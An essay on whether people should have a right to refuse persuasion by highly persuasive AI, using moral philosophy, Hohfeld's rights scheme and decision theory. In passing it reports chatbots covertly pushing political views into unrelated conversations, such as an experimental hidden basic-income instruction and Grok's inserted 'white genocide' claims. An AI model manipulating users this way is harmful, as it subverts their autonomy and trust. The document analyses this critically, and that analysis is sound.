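# A right to decline persuasion by highly persuasive AI

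## What a right to decline persuasion would protect

A right to decline persuasion is a person's power to refuse an attempt to change what they believe or do, and so oblige others to stop or not to begin. Householders claim something like it when they put up a sign telling salespeople not to knock. AI has made the question of such a right more pressing, because AI systems now change people's views in written conversation more than expert human persuaders do, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). People disagree about whether anyone should have this right against these systems, and whether a refusal would work in practice.

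Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help with her household budget. It sets out her rent, food and debt repayments. Without being asked, it then says that a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, would ease the strain, and gives two reasons for it.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot of this kind. For 1,422 of the 3,160 American voters in their experiment, they gave it a hidden instruction to watch for talk of jobs, money or taxes and to add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation, arguing against the person's own view. This is stealth persuasion, slipped into a conversation about something else, as opposed to overt persuasion, where the conversation is plainly aimed at changing a view. A less subtle case occurred outside experiments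 in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

### What there is to refuse

A right to decline persuasion could cover contact, meaning messages that a chatbot, or a campaign using one, sends before a person has asked for anything. A rule about contact would not help the woman with the budget, because she opened the conversation herself. She is more likely to object to argument, meaning a case for a view on a public question she did not raise.

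Unrequested advice is a separate matter because it concerns her own life. The chatbot might urge her to move somewhere cheaper or sell her car. She may enjoy arguing about politics but resent this kind of advice, or the reverse. The line between requested and unrequested advice is hard to draw, since asking for a budget is already asking for advice of some sort. That request covers a suggestion to cancel an unused subscription, but not a suggestion to leave a partner who overspends.

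She might also tolerate argument and advice but refuse to have them tailored to her. The budget shows that she is behind on her debts, so a chatbot could choose the case for basic income that works best on people in that position. That would be profiling, which means using data about a person to predict traits or behaviour, often to choose what to show them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, see little wrong with tailoring in itself. Someone with a history of burnout, for example, has good reason to hear the case for a rest. But they add that the same knowledge makes manipulation more effective, as when a chatbot frightens someone it has identified as anxious. The Oxford philosopher Thomas Mitchell goes further and argues that a campaign that selects who sees which arguments is liable to mislead its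 audience even when every argument is sound. A listener can check only the arguments she receives, not those the campaign sends to other people.

None of this depends on persuasion being bad for people. Many people pay for it, in weight-loss programmes and educational coaching, and a person could sensibly want a chatbot that nags her about exercise but says nothing about elections.

### Why a ban on manipulation is not enough

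Persuasion means influencing what someone believes or does by communication, without force or threat. El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as influence that a person can at least in theory resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI system's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which they can inspect and reject. It is manipulative if it is likely to have the same kind of effect by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and mental short cuts, in ways that damage people's ability to decide for themselves. Coercion is not persuasion, because it moves people by threats or other pressure that they cannot reasonably resist.

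The two kinds of persuasion often occur together, but the distinction between them determines what a ban on manipulation would cover. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. They distinguish harms caused by the outcome of persuasion, such as a diet that turns into an eating disorder, from harms in the process itself, such as damage to a person's autonomy. Both kinds of persuasion can lead to harmful outcomes, but on their account only manipulation does harm in the process, so a law aimed at that harm would not restrict honest argument.

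The budget chatbot shows how much a ban on manipulation would leave out. Whether the chatbot manipulates depends on the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that philosophers still dispute it. An influential account from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defines manipulation as hidden influence, which plausibly covers a chatbot with a concealed instruction. But if the chatbot announced that it favours basic income, gave accurate figures and answered objections fairly, a ban on hidden influence would not apply, and the woman would still have half a budget and an argument she did not want. Other accounts treat manipulation as pressure. A ban based on these would cover the chatbot if it kept on at her after she objected, since nagging is a standard example, but it would not stop the chatbot from starting.

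The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a right against manipulation and applied it to AI, but that right is narrower than a right to decline persuasion. Whether honest argument can wrong the person who hears it is a separate question. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that it can when it comes from distrust of her judgement and intrudes on her own affairs. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, argues that the wrong lies in acting against her will.

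### Liberty, claim and power

The word "right" covers several relations between people. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives plain examples of each.

A liberty (Hohfeld's own word was "privilege") is the absence of a duty. A walker may pick up a shell on the beach because she has no duty to leave it there, and a user may close the chat window because she owes nobody her attention. But her liberty places no duty on anyone else. The company that runs the chatbot may start persuading her again tomorrow, and if she walks away from the argument, she also loses the budget. The liberty to leave gives little protection to a captive audience, meaning people who cannot avoid a message without giving up something they are entitled to, such as their home or job. An employee whose firm answers questions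 about pay only through a chatbot is close to that position.

A claim is a right that someone else has a duty to respect. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her. If users had a claim against unrequested political argument, a company would wrong them by starting such an argument, even if they had never said anything about it.

A power is the ability to change what people owe. A ship's captain who orders a sailor to scrub the deck gives him a new duty, and a householder who invites a neighbour in lifts the neighbour's duty to keep out. The right to decline is essentially a power of the captain's kind. The company may argue until the user says no, which gives it a duty to stop.

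Under an opt-out, persuaders are at liberty to contact a person until she says no, after which they have a duty not to. Under an opt-in, they have that duty until she says yes. A person who does nothing is therefore protected from persuasion only under an opt-in.

Hohfeld's scheme has one more element, the immunity, which protects a person from other people's powers. Without an immunity, a company could write into its terms of service that all refusals lapse with the next version of the product.

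### Who would owe the duty

Several parties may influence a single sentence in a chat. By training the model, the developer strongly influences what it will argue for and whether it can recognise a refusal. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could sway public contests by choosing which positions their models will defend.

A company other than the developer may deploy the model in its own product, usually with standing instructions that users never see. Velez and colleagues were in this position when they used models from DeepSeek and Anthropic and wrote the instruction about basic income themselves. A claim that held only against developers would not have protected their participants.

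A campaign for a party, charity or brand might not train or run the system itself. It supplies the message and chooses the audience, and its natural duty would be to find out, before making contact, who has refused.

The state would have to enforce refusals against other persuaders, but it can also be a persuader itself. People might want to refuse a health ministry's chatbot that encourages vaccination, for example. Although the right only requires others to hold back, enforcing it would mean paying for inspectors and courts.

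The last thing to consider is the conduct of the AI system itself. Courts cannot fine a chatbot, so its duties are really duties on its developer and deployer to make it behave in certain ways. Persuasion that nobody planned is hard to cover. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) recalls the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was checking the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory language in 2022 and became convinced that it was sentient. Google had not wanted to convince him of that, so a right that covered only deliberate campaigns would miss his case. El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions would fit it better because they are based on an output's likely effect on the listener and do not require intent. But a duty based on them would make companies answer for effects they never sought, and they might respond by making their systems say less about anything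 contentious.

### From leaving the chat to a ban

At one end of the range of possible rules, a person's only protection is to leave the conversation. Everyone has that already.

A setting would go further. It could, for example, turn off political argument but leave the rest of the chatbot working, so the woman could finish her budget. But it would cover only the product in which she found it, and would work only as well as the company had built it. With a public register, she wouldn't have to look for a setting in each product, because one entry would bind every persuader within the scheme. Registers work best when a campaign initiates contact, because it can check the list before it sends anything. They work less well for arguments inside a chat, because the chatbot would have to know who she is before it could honour her entry.

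Under opt-in by default she need do nothing. Companies and campaigns would have to ask first, and much would hang on how they asked.

A ban differs in kind from all of these because it would give her a claim but no power over it. Even if she wanted a chatbot to argue with her, she could not have one. A ban would also be very hard to write. Burtell and Woodside argue that almost anything may persuade somebody of something, so a ban on all AI persuasion would either cover much of AI or leave many loopholes. They also consider a narrower ban that would let only a few trusted governments or companies run highly persuasive systems, but doubt that countries would agree on whom to trust.

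### How researchers measure persuasion

How much protection people need depends in part on how strongly AI persuades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. Because answers drift between ratings, a randomly assigned comparison group also rated the policy before and after chatting with an AI about something neutral. The persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for where people started. If people who began at 50 finish at 60 after a persuasive chat and at 52 after a neutral one, the effect is 8 percentage points.

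Such figures come with a margin of error. Hackenburg and colleagues hired ordinary members of the public as persuaders and measured an effect of 4.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.3 to 6.1. A confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that the data leave plausible. If it includes zero, the experiment has not ruled out that there was no effect.

Other researchers use other scales, and they often compare results across them using the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, one overt conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. That was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points if the scale ran from 0 to 100. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the effect was 21 percentage points. This last number is the largest because it measures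 the share of people who changed sides. Someone who goes from neutral to mild support moves only one step on the five-point scale but counts as a whole new supporter on the yes-or-no question. Percentage-point effects on a rating scale and on a vote are therefore not directly comparable.

Velez and colleagues' main estimate for stealth persuasion averages over everyone given the persuasive chatbot, including people whose conversations never touched on basic income. A small figure could therefore mean that the arguments were weak or that they were rare.

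People can also change a rating without changing their behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, so one percentage point of the bonus is one penny per person. They also followed up with their participants months later, since most of a conversation's immediate effect on someone's opinion may have faded by then.

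## Philosophical arguments about autonomy and unwanted persuasion

How much an AI changes people's minds cannot settle whether a company should have to stop trying to persuade a woman when she tells it to. A conversation that changes her mind about basic income may do her no wrong, and a failed attempt to persuade her may still wrong her. Philosophers who defend limits on persuasion mostly appeal to autonomy, a person's capacity to run her life by her own decisions, as do many who oppose such limits.

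### Manipulation and hidden influence

Joseph Raz set out an influential account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning that others do not coerce or manipulate her. Coercion takes options away, whereas manipulation leaves them in place but distorts how she reaches decisions or forms preferences. For Raz, manipulation violates her independence, and therefore her autonomy, because it subjects her will to another's, even when she has plenty of options and ends up better off.

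Raz's argument applies to the budget chatbot with the concealed instruction, because someone else decided to use the woman's request for help with rent and debts to change her politics. It does not apply to accidental persuasion, as in Blake Lemoine's case, because Raz's complaint concerns a relation between two people's wills, and accidental persuasion involves only one. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) closes that gap by counting as manipulation any subtle and covert influence that an AI system has on a user's thoughts without her full awareness, whether or not anyone intended it. But under this definition a user can be manipulated without anyone being obviously to blame, since data providers, developers and operators may each have contributed a little.

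Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that manipulation threatens autonomy mainly because it is hidden. People live among countless influences and stay in charge of their decisions because they can notice those influences and allow for them. They cannot do this with a hidden influence, which can therefore lead them towards ends they have not chosen, or make them act for reasons that are not really theirs. The argument applies even when the manipulator means well. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. Susser and colleagues accept that a greater good can outweigh this harm, for instance when manipulation is the only way to save a life in immediate danger.

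They also think that open persuasion is almost always acceptable, so their argument seems to support disclosure more than refusal. Yet they doubt that a notice would be enough. To neutralise a hidden influence, a person would have to know who is behind it, what methods they are using and why. Few users could learn all that about a chatbot, and fewer would want to take the time. Refusing is easier, because a person can turn down an attempt at persuasion without understanding how it works.

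*Manipulation as Theft* (Cass Sunstein, 2021) gives two arguments for a moral right against manipulation. The first is that manipulation, like lying, denies people agency and insults their dignity. The second is about welfare: people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so replacing their choices with an outsider's tends to leave them worse off. The welfare argument doesn't apply where the manipulator knows better, which leaves only the argument from respect. A chatbot that has read a woman's bank statements and all the benefits rules may know things about her finances that she does not, though it may still be wrong about what matters to her.

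Sunstein is more cautious about law. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* (Faraoni, 2023) quotes an earlier definition of his, under which an action is manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective choice. A judge would struggle to say how much is sufficient, so Sunstein would begin by prohibiting particular practices.

Sarah Buss doubts the premise, shared by Raz and by Susser and colleagues, that manipulation undermines autonomy. In *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), she points out that people govern themselves even though they always decide in partial ignorance of their circumstances and of what is moving them. Manipulation usually adds to this ignorance or influences people's feelings without removing their ability to weigh things up and choose, so they usually still govern themselves. Buss adds that people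 value some relationships that involve manipulation, such as seduction.

One answer is that autonomy comes in degrees. Philosophers often imagine "global" manipulation, in which someone rewrites a person's whole outlook, and most think the victim loses free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that everyday manipulation does something similar on a smaller scale. Even so, Buss seems right about mild cases, since a woman who reads two slanted sentences about basic income can still make up her own mind. Buss still thinks manipulation is usually wrong, and looks for the reason in what people owe one another as persons. If she is right, a defender of the right to decline does not have to prove that persuasion damages anyone's capacity to think.

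### Good reasons pressed on someone unasked

Unlike the arguments above, Tsai's applies to a chatbot that announces its view and argues for it honestly. Tsai argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, meaning that it can interfere with her agency for her own good. Philosophers often assume it cannot, since she remains free to reject the reasons. In Tsai's counter-example, Peter's adult daughter Claire has offers from law schools and philosophy PhD programmes, and another month to decide. Peter thinks she will decide badly, so that very evening he gives her income statistics, placement data and testimonials. He makes it plain that he wants her to choose law, and he is not open to her changing his mind.

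Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, sets out the conditions that are together enough, on Tsai's view, to make such persuasion paternalistic:

1. The persuader distrusts the listener's ability to gather and weigh evidence in a way that serves her own good.
2. He conveys that distrust to her, directly or indirectly.
3. He intrudes on her deliberation, so that she cannot engage with the reasons independently, as she must if the decision is to be her own.

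Claire can object even if every fact Peter presents is true and she would be better off as a lawyer. In a passage that Susser and colleagues quote, T. M. Scanlon says he wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better, and that he feels this more strongly about choosing his career.

Galley replies that all of Tsai's conditions come in degrees, and that Peter looks bad for reasons that have little to do with persuasion itself. He brings too much material too soon, and he will not listen. If he had thought only that Claire might have missed a particular article, and had been ready to hear her answer, few people would complain. Galley adds that all persuasion involves some distrust, because nobody argues with a person they trust to reach the conclusion alone. Bondy (2024), in *Philosophy and Rhetoric*, also disputes Tsai's view and maintains that if rational persuasion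 is ever paternalistic, the interference is with a person's inquiry.

Galley's reply works better for fathers than for chatbots. Peter can be ready to change his mind, but the budget chatbot will argue against the next user's view under the same hidden instruction, however well this user answers it. Tsai's argument is also hard to apply to chatbots, because it depends on an insulting attitude and a chatbot may have no attitude to anyone. In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai separates the insult of distrust from the intrusion on a person's sphere of control. He thinks that insult is central when a friend or relative interferes, whereas people mind paternalistic laws mainly because those laws limit their choices. Hearing from one's in-laws that one should save more is more insulting than hearing an official say that Americans should. A company's chatbot addresses a person about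 her own debts, as an in-law would, but on behalf of an institution that may have no opinion of her. The complaint that it intrudes on her sphere of control is therefore easier to defend than the complaint that it insults her.

Tsai also argues that a close relationship can justify interference that would be wrong from a stranger. A friend who hides someone's cigarettes can cite their shared history and mutual trust as justification, but the company behind a chatbot cannot, even if the chatbot sounds friendly.

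A larger gap in Tsai's argument is that it covers only paternalistic persuasion, which requires concern for the other person's good. A campaign that wants a voter's support, or a shop that wants a customer's money, is not being paternalistic when it presses good reasons on them. The argument therefore applies to a health chatbot that nags its user, but not to most political and commercial persuasion.

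On the view in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, unwanted persuasion is wrong because it goes against the listener's will. A person's will counts in matters that are hers to control, including her attention, so someone who keeps trying to persuade her after she has refused wrongs her. This is true whether or not the persuader distrusts her, means to benefit her, or is dishonest. For example, a friend who reveals the end of a film to someone who asked not to know wrongs her even though what the friend says is true.

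This is the most promising basis for a right to decline, but it needs limits. A man may not want his wife to mention his drinking, and a manager may not want to hear complaints from staff. The wife and the staff do no wrong by speaking anyway, because they have a stake in the matter and few other ways to be heard. A company whose chatbot volunteers opinions on tax has a weaker claim to be heard, because it has other ways to express its views and the user came for something else.

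Mitchell and Douglas, in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (2024), go further than Tsai. They argue that some rational persuasion shares features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong, and that such cases are especially likely online. They therefore reject the common view that a persuader who sticks to reasons does no wrong because he leaves people free to make up their own minds. On their account, other considerations can outweigh the wrong in such persuasion. It gives a persuader a reason to hold back, but it doesn't give the listener a right to make him do so.

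### Cognitive liberty and mental self-determination

In 1942 Frank Murphy, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote that "Freedom to think is absolute of its own nature", because even the most tyrannical government could not control what people think. Cheong quotes this as an example of a belief that AI now challenges. If nobody could control thoughts, the law had little need to protect them. Lawyers have mostly treated freedom of thought as a declaration with few practical uses, which several scholars want to change.

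Farahany (2023), in *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI*, defines cognitive liberty as a right to self-determination over our brains and mental experiences. She traces it to John Locke's idea that people own and govern themselves and to John Stuart Mill's view that liberty is necessary for moral progress. It includes the familiar rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought, and adds a right to use technologies that change one's own brain. Someone who wants a chatbot to argue her out of smoking would be exercising her cognitive liberty, and a ban on persuasive AI would infringe it.

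Farahany's definition of cognitive liberty gives people a right against "unwanted interference" with mental privacy and freedom of thought, but it does not say when talk becomes interference. This is a problem because every conversation changes a brain a little. If talk counts as interference whenever it is unwanted, cognitive liberty comes close to the view that persuasion wrongs people when it goes against their will, and it needs the same kind of boundary.

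Faraoni argues for a right to mental self-determination. Privacy lets a person withhold information about herself, and freedom of thought and expression lets her hold and voice a thought. Neither, in his view, protects the process by which she forms the thought. He thinks this process needs protection now because AI can adapt its influence to one person as it interacts with her. A cafeteria owner can put the salad in front of the dessert for everybody, but an online system can rearrange the whole cafeteria for each customer and do so again when she hesitates.

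Faraoni may not have identified a new right. He says that existing fundamental rights already imply and presuppose it, and Cheong would rather revive freedom of thought than add another right. Giving the right its own name may help courts see what they are protecting. But Faraoni is concerned with hidden manipulation that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, so the right would not cover a chatbot that is honest but tiresome.

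### Freedom of expression and the listener's refusal

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic case on the other side. Mill argued that society should not suppress opinions, because nobody is infallible and a silenced opinion may be true. He thought that even a false opinion keeps people from holding the true one as a dead dogma, and that someone who knows only her own side of a case knows little even of that. As Cholbi (2016) notes, Mill ruled out compelling people to act but permitted reasoning with, persuading and entreating them. Mill even allowed others to offer a person considerations to aid his judgement, or press them on him uninvited, so long as he remains the final judge.

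Mill's view that we may obtrude arguments on people is awkward for a right to decline, which would let them stop this. But his argument is against silencing people, and a listener who refuses to hear a speaker does not silence him. Mill also said that we may avoid the company of people we think badly of. In Hohfeld's terms, he gives the persuader a liberty to try and the listener a liberty to walk away, but gives neither a claim against the other. That arrangement worked tolerably among Victorian neighbours, who eventually tired of arguing, but it works less well when the persuader never tires and walking away means losing the budget.

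Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) argues that a legitimate state has only the powers that citizens could accept while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Autonomous people must judge for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on, so they could not leave those judgments to the state. The law therefore may not restrict expression on the ground that it will give people false beliefs or convince them that some harmful act is worth doing.

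Scanlon later came to think autonomy too vague a basis and turned to people's interests as speakers, audiences and bystanders. Godfrey-Smith (2026) describes the 1972 paper as "mostly now disowned by him" but still draws on it in connecting autonomy with broad tolerance of expression. A legally enforceable right to decline would restrict expression, because the law would punish a company for continuing to speak. If the 1972 argument is sound, Scanlon's principle rules out such a law when the reason for it is that the chatbot might convince the user of something false. The principle does not apply when the reason is that the user said no, because that reason does not depend on what she would have come to believe.

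David Strauss, an American constitutional scholar, defended a similar rule in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991). His persuasion principle holds that the government may not restrict speech because it is likely to persuade people to do something the government considers harmful. By persuasion he means an appeal to reason, so the principle does not protect lies. He compares violating the principle to lying, because a government that withholds an argument from people in case it convinces them interferes with their control over their own reasoning, as a liar does.

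When someone declines to hear an argument, nobody else takes over her reasoning, so the comparison with lying is no objection to her refusal or to a law that enforces it. A ban is different because the government would decide which arguments reach people who want to hear them. Galley would add that withholding arguments from people because one doubts they can handle them is itself paternalistic. An opt-in default falls between the two, since the government chooses the starting point but anyone can change it by saying so.

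Strauss's principle is a bigger problem for a right that covers only *highly persuasive* AI. Such a law would single out speech because it persuades, which seems to be the reason for restricting speech that he rules out. Its defenders could extend it to all AI persuasion, just as a no-callers sign applies to both good and bad salespeople. Or they could argue that extreme persuasive skill weakens the link between persuasion and reason that Strauss relies on.

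### Does a gap in skill matter?

The philosopher Patricia Greenspan says the problem with manipulation is "unfair terms of social exchange". A large gap in persuasive skill might seem unfair in itself, like a boxing match between a heavyweight and a flyweight.

Unequal skill at arguing cannot fully explain why some persuasion wrongs people. Suppose an adult takes a statistics class with a brilliant and honest teacher who argues far better than she does, and she goes home believing a dozen things she would have denied that morning. The teacher has not wronged her, but a car seller with a much smaller advantage may well do so, even if he says nothing false.

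A gap in skill between persuader and listener is harmless when the persuader is a teacher, but it makes things worse when he is a seller. The teacher argues for a conclusion because he thinks it is true, and he would withdraw it if a student found a mistake. The car seller chose his conclusion before the customer came in, and he would argue just as well for another car if it paid a better commission. A clumsy seller usually fails to sell a bad car because its faults tend to come out. A skilled seller can sell it anyway, so the customer's conviction is weaker evidence about the car.

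By this test, Velez and colleagues' chatbot is a seller, because the side it took depended on the listener's view rather than on the evidence about basic income. A chatbot whose conclusions changed with the evidence would be closer to the teacher. Users can rarely tell from one conversation which kind they are using.

Suppose next that no reply could ever succeed. Nobody can rebut the proof that there is no largest prime number, but a student loses nothing by failing to, because she can check each step and would find any gap. The case is different if a persuader could win her over to either side of any question. She can inspect every reason he gives, and every reason may be accurate, but she would have accepted the opposite case just as readily. This looks like rational persuasion, but in practice she would never reject a reason.

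In that situation her own judgement matters only before the conversation starts. A right to leave halfway would do little for her, since the persuader could talk her into staying. A right to refuse in advance would protect her much better, provided that he could not approach her to talk her out of using it. A human who could argue anyone into anything would raise the same worry, though he would reach fewer people. On present evidence AI is nowhere near this persuasive, since even overt persuasion leaves many people unconvinced. But the right to refuse would matter more as AI systems become more persuasive, even if they never lie.

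### Duties to hear people out

A refusal to listen can wrong other people. A juror must not refuse to hear the defence case, because someone else's liberty depends on her verdict. Voters help choose laws that bind their neighbours, and parents decide for children who cannot decide for themselves. Galley imagines a pregnant woman, Rebecca, who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. If she also refused to hear any evidence about them, the child would bear the risk.

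Rini (2018), in *Abortion, Ultrasound, and Moral Persuasion*, argues that people have a general duty to be open to sincere moral persuasion, because openness lets them take part in relationships in which each person respects the other's agency. She concludes that, in at least some cases, a woman seeking an abortion ought to look at ultrasound images of the fetus. But she opposes laws that force women to look, because compulsion is incompatible with the respect for agency that the duty is based on.

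The best reply to the objection that people have a duty to listen is that they can have this duty and still have a right to refuse, because rights often protect choices that a person ought not to make. For example, someone who switches off all political news may be a poor citizen, but nobody may force her to listen to it.

Even the juror, whose duty a court will enforce, has to hear only the evidence that the court admits, under rules that give both sides a turn, and must shut out everybody else. She would breach that duty if she let a chatbot argue for the defendant's guilt outside court. Voters and parents have more freedom to choose their sources. Rebecca could meet her duty to her child by talking to a midwife, and that duty does not require her to listen to every company that has a view on vaccines. The reply fails if she refuses every source, or if a chatbot is the only one she can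 realistically consult. A right to decline persuasion should not stop a chatbot from warning her that a medicine she has asked about is dangerous to infants.

Rini's reason for the duty also applies only weakly to chatbots. It depends on reciprocity, which a chatbot with fixed instructions doesn't offer. The woman may win the argument and still hear the same case from it tomorrow. She may still have a duty to think about a good argument once she has heard it, wherever it came from. The duty has limits even between people. Davis and Finlayson (2021), in *When Should we be Open to Persuasion?*, accept that openness can show respect but warn that open-mindedness about morally objectionable claims carries moral risks as well as risks to what a person believes and knows.

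Galley thinks people too often give up on persuading one another, but he accepts that some times and places are wrong for it. In his story, a professor named David is on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation when he hears of Rebecca's plan as she serves him coffee. David would do nothing wrong by staying quiet, because she has six tables to look after. Even if the diner were empty, he might owe it to her not to start an argument where she works. If she came to his lecture, he could argue as hard as he liked. A woman who opens a chatbot to sort out her rent is in much the same position as Rebecca at work.

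## When refusing to listen is rational

A person may have a reason to refuse to hear an argument, even if making it would not wrong her, because listening may lead her to believe more falsehoods. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, seems to rule this out. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never lowers her expected payoff by looking at free information before she decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

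### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Write p(s) for the probability that the world is in state s, and u(a, s) for the payoff of act a in that state. Someone who decides now can expect

max over a of Σ p(s) u(a, s).

If she first learns which of several results e has occurred, and then decides, she can expect

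Σ p(e) × [max over a of Σ p(s | e) u(a, s)].

In the first expression she picks one act whatever the result, while in the second she may pick a different act for each result. If she still picked the same act every time, the two expressions would be equal, because her probabilities after learning average out to the ones she began with. So learning first is never worse, and it is better if there is any chance that a result would change her choice.

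The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls this conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and turns to what the proof presupposes. Someone much better at persuasion than the listener can break several of its assumptions:

- Listening costs nothing. A chatbot that never tires can use up her whole evening.
- She knows how likely she would be to hear this case if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Against a much stronger persuader she may badly underestimate how good a case he could make for a falsehood.
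- She changes her beliefs by Bayes's rule, so that her confidence rises exactly as far as the evidence warrants. A skilled persuader can make it rise further.
- Listening does not affect anything that her payoff depends on, apart from her own choice. But a seller who learns during the conversation how worried she is can raise the price.
- Her goals stay the same. If the persuader changes what she wants, the theorem does not say whether to measure her payoff by her old goals or her new ones.

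### A persuader who wins too often

Suppose a persuader argues for 100 claims, 30 of which are true. He convinces a listener of 90 per cent of the true claims and 80 per cent of the false ones, so she accepts 27 truths and 56 falsehoods. The chance that a claim she accepts is true is 27 out of 83, or about 33 per cent. Being convinced should therefore barely raise her confidence in a claim from the initial 30 per cent.

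If she believes whatever convinces her, she accepts those 83 claims and rejects the other 17. She is then right about 41 of the 100 claims, the 27 true ones she accepts and the 14 false ones she rejects. If she never listened and kept rejecting every claim, she would be right about the 70 that are false.

The result reverses if the persuader is much better at arguing for truths. If he still succeeds with 90 per cent of the true claims but only 10 per cent of the false ones, he convinces the listener of 27 truths and 7 falsehoods, and she is right about 90 of the 100 claims.

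| Persuader | Convinces her of true claims | Convinces her of false claims | Chance that a claim is true once she is convinced | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because she refuses | – | – | – | 70 |
| Strong, barely better with truths | 90% | 80% | 33% | 41 |
| Weak, barely better with truths | 9% | 8% | 33% | 67 |
| Strong, much better with truths | 90% | 10% | 79% | 90 |

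Acting on what the persuader convinces her of is better than refusing to listen only if he convinces her of more truths than falsehoods. Since false claims outnumber true ones by 70 to 30, he must be more than 2.3 times as likely to convince her of a true claim as of a false one. If he convinced her of 90 per cent of the true claims, he would have to convince her of less than 39 per cent of the false ones. Some experiments suggest that AI systems are about as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones, which would put them well short of that ratio.

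The weak persuader in the table is no more truthful than the strong one, and being convinced by either is equally poor evidence that a claim is true. The weak persuader does much less damage because he seldom convinces the listener, so she usually keeps her original view. This is a reason to worry about highly persuasive systems in particular, even if they are no less honest than the people they replace.

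None of this contradicts Good. An ideal reasoner who talked to the 90-and-80 persuader would notice that she was convinced, work out that the claim still had only a 33 per cent chance of being true, and reject it. She would be right 70 times and would have lost only the time. But few people can feel sure of a claim and still treat it as probably false. A listener who could not correct for her conviction afterwards can do the arithmetic before the conversation and refuse to listen instead.

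Even this persuader would be worth hearing for some decisions. If he claims that a boiler is dangerous, a 30 per cent chance that it is may be enough for her to pay for a repair. On the 17 occasions when he fails to convince her, the chance drops to about 18 per cent, and she might reasonably save her money. She learns more from his failures than from his successes, but only if she can use them as coolly as the ideal reasoner would.

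### Honest evidence from an interested party

A persuader can get his way more often than the facts seem to justify without lying or exploiting any weakness in how people reason. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as freeing a guilty one. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but he must report the full outcome honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

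Without any investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the test implicates someone, the judge thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of guilt. She is then indifferent between the verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. (The prosecutor could avoid relying on this assumption by making the test very slightly more accurate.) She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

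She correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right 70 times, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. Consistent with Good's theorem, the evidence has made her decisions no worse, but it has made them no better. She still makes 30 mistakes, but she now convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones. Under Bayes's rule, her beliefs must average 30 per cent, as they do here, with 60 defendants at 50 per cent and 40 at zero. But the rule does not limit how often the prosecutor can bring her just to the point where she convicts.

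The judge gains nothing by listening, so even a small inconvenience, such as losing an hour, would make refusing the better choice. She could also insist on stronger evidence. If she thought a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she would convict only when at least 90 per cent sure of guilt, and the prosecutor's best test would then implicate only about 3 innocent people along with the 30 guilty. So a listener who is harder to persuade may get better information. But the judge can insist on stronger evidence only because she knows exactly how the prosecutor chose his, and someone talking to a chatbot rarely knows how its evidence was chosen.

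### When the persuader supplies the interpretation

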